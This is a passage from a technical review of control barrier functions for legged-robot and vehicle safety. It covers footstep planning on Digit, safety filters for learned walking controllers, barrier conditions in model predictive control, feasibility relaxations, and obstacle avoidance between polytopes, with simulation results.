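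Peng and colleagues remove this difficulty by choosing the headings first. Before each optimisation, they calculate a smooth turn towards the goal over the next three steps, at no more than about 28 degrees per second. The sines and cosines of the headings are then known, so the limits on speed and reach become linear. Peng and colleagues allow forward speeds from −0.1 to 0.8 m/s and reduce the upper limit during turns. A limit on sideways velocity changes sign with the standing foot, so that the next foot lands on the correct side and the legs don't cross.

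They enclose each obstacle in a convex polygon and define h as the robot's distance from the nearest-point line, which Usevitch and colleagues later used for other systems. The convex shape keeps the line from cutting through the obstacle. Each obstacle within 4 m adds one constraint on h. The planner keeps the lines fixed over its prediction horizon. Because the obstacles do not move, this makes the plan more conservative but not unsafe.

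In the worked example, this change of h affects whether a permitted foothold exists, as well as the computing time. The robot is 1 m from the line, and γ = 0.3 requires it to stay at least 0.7 m away. If the obstacle's motion brings the line 12 cm closer, the robot may advance 18 cm, compared with 12 cm under the squared-distance barrier. It can now satisfy the condition by landing its foot 15 cm ahead, which is within its 17 cm reach. The permitted advances differ because squared distance falls by a larger share during the step, even though both barriers describe the same limit for a head-on approach and use the same γ.

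Peng and colleagues tested the planner on Digit in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The planner updated the next foothold 20 times a second, while another controller adjusted the joints 1,000 times a second. In two random environments with eight stationary polygons each, Digit walked from one corner of a 10 m square to the opposite one without falling or hitting anything. It took 75 steps and about 31 seconds on average.

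Because its headings were fixed, Digit always faced the goal and had to shuffle sideways around obstacles in its way. Peng and colleagues then added a path planner that supplied intermediate goals, so that Digit turned and walked forwards more often. This reduced the journey to 62 steps and 26 seconds. In the tests, the quadratic program was fast enough to guide a simulated humanoid in real time. The tests did not include moving obstacles, and Peng and colleagues left hardware tests to future work.

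### Correcting a learned controller's footsteps

Barrier conditions can also constrain a controller that does not plan with a model. In *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, Paredes and Hereid (2026) train a neural network to choose Digit's footholds by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at increasing a numerical reward. They cite the 2019 survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues for the discrete exponential barrier, not the 2017 paper. Their barriers apply to the robot's own body instead of obstacles. One keeps the feet at least 8 cm apart sideways, and others limit how far and how fast the body may move relative to the standing foot.

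They predict the next state with a version of the pendulum that tracks angular momentum about the standing foot instead of velocity, which they describe as more accurate for real robots. During training, the network loses reward whenever the model predicts that the network's chosen foothold will violate the barrier condition, and the penalty grows exponentially with the size of the violation. When the robot is walking, a filter replaces any such foothold with the nearest permitted one.

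The filter needs no optimisation software, even when the constraint is not convex. For example, one barrier limits the pendulum's sideways energy so that the body swings back before it passes over the standing foot. A step satisfies this limit only if the foot lands far enough from the body on either side, so the permitted positions form two separate intervals on a line. The filter finds the nearest permitted position by comparing a few numbers.

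Paredes and Hereid compared four versions in simulation. They commanded Digit to speed up to 1.2 m/s while a force of 300 N forwards and 300 N sideways pushed it for 0.4 seconds at regular intervals. They then added up how far the feet came inside the 8 cm limit at each landing and divided the totals by the worst one:

| Training | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1.0 | 0.23 |
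| Reward with safety penalty | 0.13 | 0 |

The training penalty reduced violations more than the filter did. With the penalty, the network learned to place the robot's feet well away from the limit, whereas the network trained without it placed them close to the limit and relied on last-moment corrections. Using the penalty and the filter together eliminated violations, but caused larger swings in sideways velocity and made the robot take longer to settle after a push. All of these figures come from one simulated scenario on flat ground, so they don't guarantee that the combination would prevent violations in other conditions.

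Of the four scores, 0.23 is the most useful for judging the filter. The filter changed each unsafe command to one that was safe under the pendulum model, yet some violations remained. Paredes and Hereid attribute them to differences between the model and the robot, and to the lower-level controller, which did not always place the foot at the position the filter specified.

### From the pendulum to the whole robot

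The proof of invariance assumes that the model predicts the next state correctly. The model is a pendulum, but Digit has 30 degrees of freedom, legs with mass, arms and a torso that rotate, and a height that varies. A foothold that satisfies the barrier condition for the pendulum may therefore leave the robot with less margin than the condition requires.

Small errors also grow from step to step. According to the map above, a foot that lands 1 cm too far ahead leaves the body 0.9 cm behind its planned position and moving 5 cm/s too slowly at the next footfall. If the controller does not correct the following foothold, the body is 3.5 cm behind after two steps. Narkhede and colleagues limit this growth by replanning from the robot's measured state up to 15 times a second, and their simulated robot stayed within 3.5 cm of the plan.

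Teng and colleagues planned paths in advance for a simulated Cassie and had a separate controller, with no safety condition of its own, follow them. When the controller received the robot's position, the error stayed below 5 cm. Without position measurements, the robot drifted by up to 80 cm over 124 steps on one path and up to 40 cm over 115 steps on another. They had enlarged the obstacles on the second path by 50 cm, which was enough to cover the drift.

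If the size of the error is known, a weaker guarantee survives. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, consider a system that satisfies the condition on average but may lose up to δ more margin than expected at each step. A robot that starts in the safe set then always satisfies

h ≥ −δ/γ.

With h measured as distance, γ = 0.3 and δ = 3.5 cm, the robot could end up 12 cm inside the boundary. The designer can compensate by enlarging the obstacle by that amount. A smaller γ increases this worst-case depth because the condition then requires less recovery after each error.

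The worst case requires many bad errors in a row, so Cosner and colleagues also bound the probability of leaving the original safe set. Their earlier bound required h to have a maximum value, but distance from an obstacle has no maximum. The new bound uses δ and the variance of the errors instead. Suppose a robot starts 2 m from an obstacle and takes 30 steps, with errors of at most 10 cm and a standard deviation of at most 5 cm. With γ = 0.01, the bound is below 0.01%. With γ = 0.3, it is almost 100%, which is too high to be useful.

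Cosner and colleagues checked the bound in 5,000 simulated trials of the pendulum passing a circular obstacle. Applying it to a real humanoid would require knowing how large that robot's errors can be, and they suggest learning their distribution from hardware. As a complementary remedy, Paredes and Hereid propose adding a continuous-time barrier to the controller that moves the joints. That controller acts throughout the step, so it could respond to an error before the next footfall.

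## From one step to many: barrier conditions in model predictive control

The DCLF-DCBF controller optimises only the next step, so a robot heading for its goal can walk up to an obstacle and get stuck there, as in the pillar example. Planning further ahead helps, as it did for the footstep planners on Digit. Zeng and colleagues generalised the idea by adding barrier conditions to model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses its model to plan over a horizon of N steps, applies only the first input, measures the new state and plans again.

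Engineers usually keep such plans clear of obstacles with distance constraints, which require h ≥ 0 at each planned state. These constraints have no effect until the robot could reach the obstacle within its horizon. Suppose a robot is 10 m from a wall, can move up to 1 m towards it per step, and plans five steps ahead. No plan can reach the wall, so the distance constraints do not exclude any. A barrier condition with h equal to the distance and γ = 0.05 already limits the next move to 0.5 m.

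### The MPC-CBF program

Write x₀ for the measured state and x₁ to x_N for the planned ones. At every update, MPC-CBF solves this program:

minimise over the N planned inputs: p(x_N) + the sum of q(xₖ, uₖ) over k = 0, …, N − 1

subject to, for each of those k:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

xₖ ∈ X, uₖ ∈ U

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(xₖ)

and, at the end of the plan, x_N ∈ X_f

The stage cost q penalises large inputs and distance from the target at each step before the last. The terminal cost p applies to the last planned state and serves as the Lyapunov function V. Since V is now in the objective, the program needs no Lyapunov constraint or slack variable δ. The sets X and U contain the permitted states and inputs, and X_f restricts where the plan may end. The program is generally nonconvex, for the same reason as the one-step version.

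With N = 1, the controller minimises p at the next state plus the cost of one input, subject to one barrier condition. This matches DCLF-DCBF except that the Lyapunov function has moved from a constraint to the objective. With γ = 1, the barrier condition becomes h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ 0, which is an ordinary distance constraint. Zeng and colleagues' distance-constrained program differs only in applying this constraint to the current state and not to the last planned one.

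### Tests against one-step control and distance constraints

Zeng and colleagues compared the controllers on a double integrator, a point moving in a plane, with its acceleration set by the controller. The point had to travel about 7 m around a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 m, accelerating by at most 1 m/s² along each axis. Each time step was 0.2 seconds.

With γ = 0.4, DCLF-DCBF and one-step MPC-CBF produced similar paths. Both turned only when they were close to the obstacle, and neither reached the goal in the time allowed. MPC-CBF with an eight-step horizon turned earlier and reached the goal in time.

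The comparison with distance constraints gave these results, where control effort is the squared acceleration added up over the run:

| Controller | Horizon | γ | Mean time per solve (s) | Minimum distance (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC-CBF | 5 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 1.483 | 7.62 |
| MPC-CBF | 5 | 0.3 | 0.028 | 0.441 | 8.31 |
| MPC-CBF | 5 | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.110 | 8.81 |
| Distance constraints | 5 | – | no solution | – | – |
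| Distance constraints | 7 | – | 0.033 | 0.000 | 9.10 |
| Distance constraints | 15 | – | 0.048 | 0.000 | 8.54 |
| Distance constraints | 30 | – | 0.062 | 0.000 | 8.53 |

Five steps cover only one second, and a robot moving at 2 m/s needs two seconds to stop at 1 m/s². With distance constraints, the controller therefore reacted to the obstacle too late and had no permitted plans left. Longer horizons fixed this but made solves slower, and the robot still grazed the obstacle because touching it carries no penalty. MPC-CBF kept the robot away from the obstacle with the short horizon, and with a small γ it also used less control effort.

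The clearance is a by-product of slowing the approach. The condition guarantees only h ≥ 0, so a designer who needs half a metre of clearance should enlarge the obstacle in the model instead of looking for a γ that happens to produce it. The comparison also covers only one start and one obstacle.

In a simulated car race, the same method handled moving obstacles. A car with a target speed of 0.6 m/s overtook two cars travelling at 0.2 m/s, one on each side, using a 12-step horizon and ten updates a second. The barrier function used fourth powers of the distances along and across the track, so the zone to avoid around each car was a rounded rectangle. The controller knew the other cars' exact positions.

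### Choosing γ

A small γ makes the robot cautious but shrinks the set of permitted next states. If that set no longer overlaps with the states the robot can physically reach, the program has no solution.

Suppose a robot is 3 m from a wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 2 m to stop, so it is safe. In a step of 0.2 seconds it covers at least 0.38 m, even under full braking. With γ = 0.1, its distance to the wall may shrink by only 0.30 m in this step, so no input satisfies the condition. With γ = 0.2, the distance may shrink by 0.60 m in this step, and full braking satisfies the condition until the robot stops.

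With γ = 1, by contrast, the robot may continue at 2 m/s for three more steps, which leaves it 1.8 m from the wall and unable to stop in time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed γ generally gives only pointwise feasibility, meaning that a solution at one state does not imply one at the next. They had no automatic way to choose γ.

Zeng, Li and Sreenath (2021), in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, let the optimiser adjust the decay rate. Their condition is

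h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ ωₖ (1 − γ) h(xₖ), with ωₖ ≥ 0,

and the objective includes a penalty such as P(ωₖ − 1)², where P is a positive weight. When ωₖ = 1, this is the original condition. In the wall example with γ = 0.1, the robot would need to be at least 2.70 m from the wall after one step, but it can manage only 2.62 m. Lowering ω to 0.97 makes full braking permissible, and the penalty keeps ω from falling much further.

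They tested this on a triple integrator, a point on a line whose controller chooses the jerk, or rate of change of acceleration. The point had to stay on one side of a boundary. Over a grid of starting states, the relaxed program had a solution wherever the fixed-rate programs did, as well as in other states. The set of states where it had a solution did not depend on γ. In a run that started 2 m from the boundary with γ = 0.05, only the relaxed controller found a solution. Another method, which imposed a single barrier condition on each plan, also failed at that γ, and at larger values it stopped finding solutions after about five seconds.

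The designer can therefore choose a small γ for caution without making the program harder to solve. But if ω falls to zero, the barrier condition reduces to h ≥ 0, which is a distance constraint. A penalty weight P that is too small has much the same effect.

Relaxation also does not ensure recursive feasibility, which means that if the program has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Suppose the robot is 1 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s, and the horizon is two steps. With full braking, the robot would be 0.28 m from the wall at the end of the plan, so the relaxed program has a solution. One step later, no two-step plan can avoid the wall, so the program has no solution. Zeng and colleagues left the proof of recursive feasibility to later work.

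### Guaranteeing a solution at every later step

Requiring every plan to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely would rule out the last example. Dokania and Nakka (2026), in *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC*, impose this requirement with two functions. A distance function d must satisfy d ≥ 0 along the plan, and a barrier function h must satisfy h ≥ 0 at its end. In the wall example, d is the robot's distance from the wall, and h = d − v²/2 is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If the robot starts 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, every two-step plan ends with h well below zero, so the controller has no solution from the outset. If the controller has a solution at the start, the robot never enters a state without one.

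The proof builds the next plan from the current one. After the robot carries out the first input, the rest of the plan is still valid but one step too short. The plan ends in the safe set of h, and since h is a control barrier function, some input keeps the robot in that set for another step. Adding this input completes a valid new plan, which also gives the solver a good starting point. The argument assumes a perfect model, full knowledge of the state, and an h that is known to be a control barrier function and is negative at every collision. Dokania and Nakka object that the original MPC-CBF work used functions that had not been shown to be control barrier functions. The squared distance in the double-integrator test, for instance, ignores the robot's speed.

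They compared their controller with the relaxed one on a simulated unicycle, a vehicle that drives forwards or backwards and turns, near a circular obstacle. Their h subtracts the stopping distance whatever the direction of travel, so it is also negative for a fast vehicle driving past the obstacle or away from it. The relaxed controller must keep h ≥ 0 throughout, which rules out these states, but the new controller may pass through them if the plan ends safely. Of 10,000 positions, the number without a solution fell from 2,756 to 1,582 at one combination of speed and heading, and from 5,560 to 2,034 at another. These gains required a horizon of 21 steps, and the improvement was small with only two.

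The size of the gain depends on how crude h is, and it would be smaller with a barrier function that accounted for direction. The program also contains no γ, so nothing in it makes the robot slow down early or keep its distance. For a walking robot, the designer would have to find states from which it can always stop or step away, which is harder than calculating a braking distance.

Nakano, Garone and Notomista (2026) avoid online optimisation in *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility*. They use a reference governor, which moves the target of an already stable controller gradually enough that the system stays within its constraints. They compute each new target with an explicit formula. In simulation, the method performed about as well as earlier governors.

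### Robots and obstacles with corners

Most of these tests treat the robot as a point or a circle, which fails in tight spaces. A rectangular robot 15 cm long and 6 cm wide fits down a corridor 15 cm wide, but the smallest circle around it is about 16 cm across, too wide for the corridor.

In *Safety-Critical Control and Planning for Obstacle Avoidance between Polytopes*, Thirugnanam, Zeng and Sreenath (2022) model robots and obstacles as polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as polygons. The distance between two polytopes has no simple formula, so a computer finds it by searching for the closest pair of points. Placing that search inside the MPC program would make the constraint slow to evaluate and not always differentiable.

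They use duality to replace the search for the shortest distance between the shapes with a search for the widest gap between parallel lines that separate them. The solver can then choose the direction of the gap together with the robot's inputs. Any such gap is a lower bound on the distance, so if the gap satisfies the barrier condition, the true distance does too. The widest gap equals the distance, so this method rules out no motion that the original condition would allow.

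In simulation, triangular, rectangular, pentagonal and L-shaped robots drove through two mazes, reversing to avoid getting stuck. Each robot was larger than the corridor width in at least one dimension. Median solve times ranged from 29 to 85 milliseconds, but the slowest solve took 272 milliseconds.

In *Walking in Narrow Spaces* (2022), Liao, Li and colleagues applied the method to a physical robot, the four-legged A1. They modelled the robot as a rectangle 0.6 m long and 0.32 m wide. Depth cameras detected the obstacles, and the MPC program planned the body's motion and the forces on the feet for a trotting gait with fixed timing. A separate controller calculated the motor torques.

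In 48 simulated trials on a cluttered map, the robot completed 38 with polytopes and 24 with circles. On a map with a long corridor, it completed 15 of 16 with polytopes and none with circles. Some of the remaining failures came from the route planner, which ignored the robot's shape. Adding the barrier condition to the polytope constraints added only 1.55 milliseconds to the average solve and made the paths smoother. The physical robot then walked through four obstacle courses without a collision, including a passage 0.5 m wide.

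Values of γ are comparable only after allowing for the length of the step. In the notation used here, Liao and colleagues set γ to 0.02, far below the 0.3 used for Digit, but their planned steps last only about 15 milliseconds. Over a 0.4-second footstep, their setting permits a loss of about 42% of the margin.

*Challenges of Control Barrier Functions* (Zeng, 2022), a doctoral thesis supervised by Sreenath, also brings predictive barriers back to bipeds. It ends with safe navigation for a simulated Cassie. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the walking, and the planner makes its predictions using simple linear models fitted to the robot's response to commands.

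### Delayed inputs and computing time

In many simple vehicle models, acceleration takes two steps to affect position. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Iterative Convex Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, handle this with high-order barriers, the discrete counterpart of the exponential barriers used for motor torques. They define

ψ(xₖ) = h(xₖ₊₁) − (1 − γ₁) h(xₖ)

and then require ψ(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ₂) ψ(xₖ). The acceleration now appears in the condition. If h and ψ are both nonnegative at the start, both remain so.

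To speed up the solution, the controller starts from a guessed trajectory. It linearizes the dynamics around this guess and replaces each obstacle's edge with the tangent line at the point nearest the guess. This gives a convex problem, whose solution becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the trajectory converges.

For 1,000 random states of a unicycle, with a 24-step horizon and both decay rates at 0.4, the mean solving time was 0.135 seconds, compared with 29.9 seconds for the nonlinear program. The share of states without a solution was 10.2%, compared with 14.4% for the nonlinear program. With a four-step horizon, the nonlinear program failed slightly less often, in 5.8% of states compared with 6.3%.

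The speed-up is large, but 0.135 seconds is still longer than the 0.1-second control step. The nonlinear baseline was also unusually slow. Thirugnanam and colleagues solved nonlinear barrier programs in well under a tenth of a second, though for a different problem and on another computer. Liu and colleagues also weaken the safety constraint by letting the relaxation variable ω take negative values, so a plan can in principle enter the obstacle, though it incurs a heavy penalty. They acknowledge that the method does not always guarantee feasibility and safety together.

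### Learning the cost of future corrections

An ordinary barrier filter makes the smallest correction now, even if much larger ones must follow. A one-step controller could avoid such short-sighted choices without planning if it could account for the later corrections each choice would require. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate these later corrections for a safety filter like the one that corrected Digit's footholds.

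The network's output W(x) estimates the total correction still to come from state x, assuming that the barrier condition always holds. Let ℓ be the squared size of the present correction. The filter then adds the constraint

W(xₖ₊₁) − W(xₖ) + ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ η + δ,

where η is a small tolerance and δ is a slack variable with a penalty. If W were exact, the left-hand side would be zero for the best input and no smaller for any other. The barrier condition has no slack, so errors in the network can waste effort but cannot switch off the safety requirement. For the same reason, the new filter has a solution exactly when the ordinary one does, and recursive feasibility still depends on h.

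They tested the filter on a simplified quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles. In one run, the ordinary filter left the first command unchanged, which by the network's estimate raised the future cost by 2.04. The learned filter intervened at once at a cost of 0.72 and reduced the estimated future cost by 0.70. Over that run, the total correction fell from 218.0 to 93.6, and the smallest clearance rose from 6 to 22 cm. The averages over 100 starting states were:

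| Method | Total correction | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| One-step barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 |
| Learned filter | 101.3 | 3.31 |
| MPC-CBF, 15-step horizon | 83.8 | 24.97 |

All three methods kept the quadrotor safe in every run. The learned filter achieved most of the benefit of planning in about an eighth of the time. However, Autenrieb and colleagues trained and tested the network with the same two obstacles in the same places. MPC-CBF can handle a new obstacle by adding constraints, whereas the network would need retraining.
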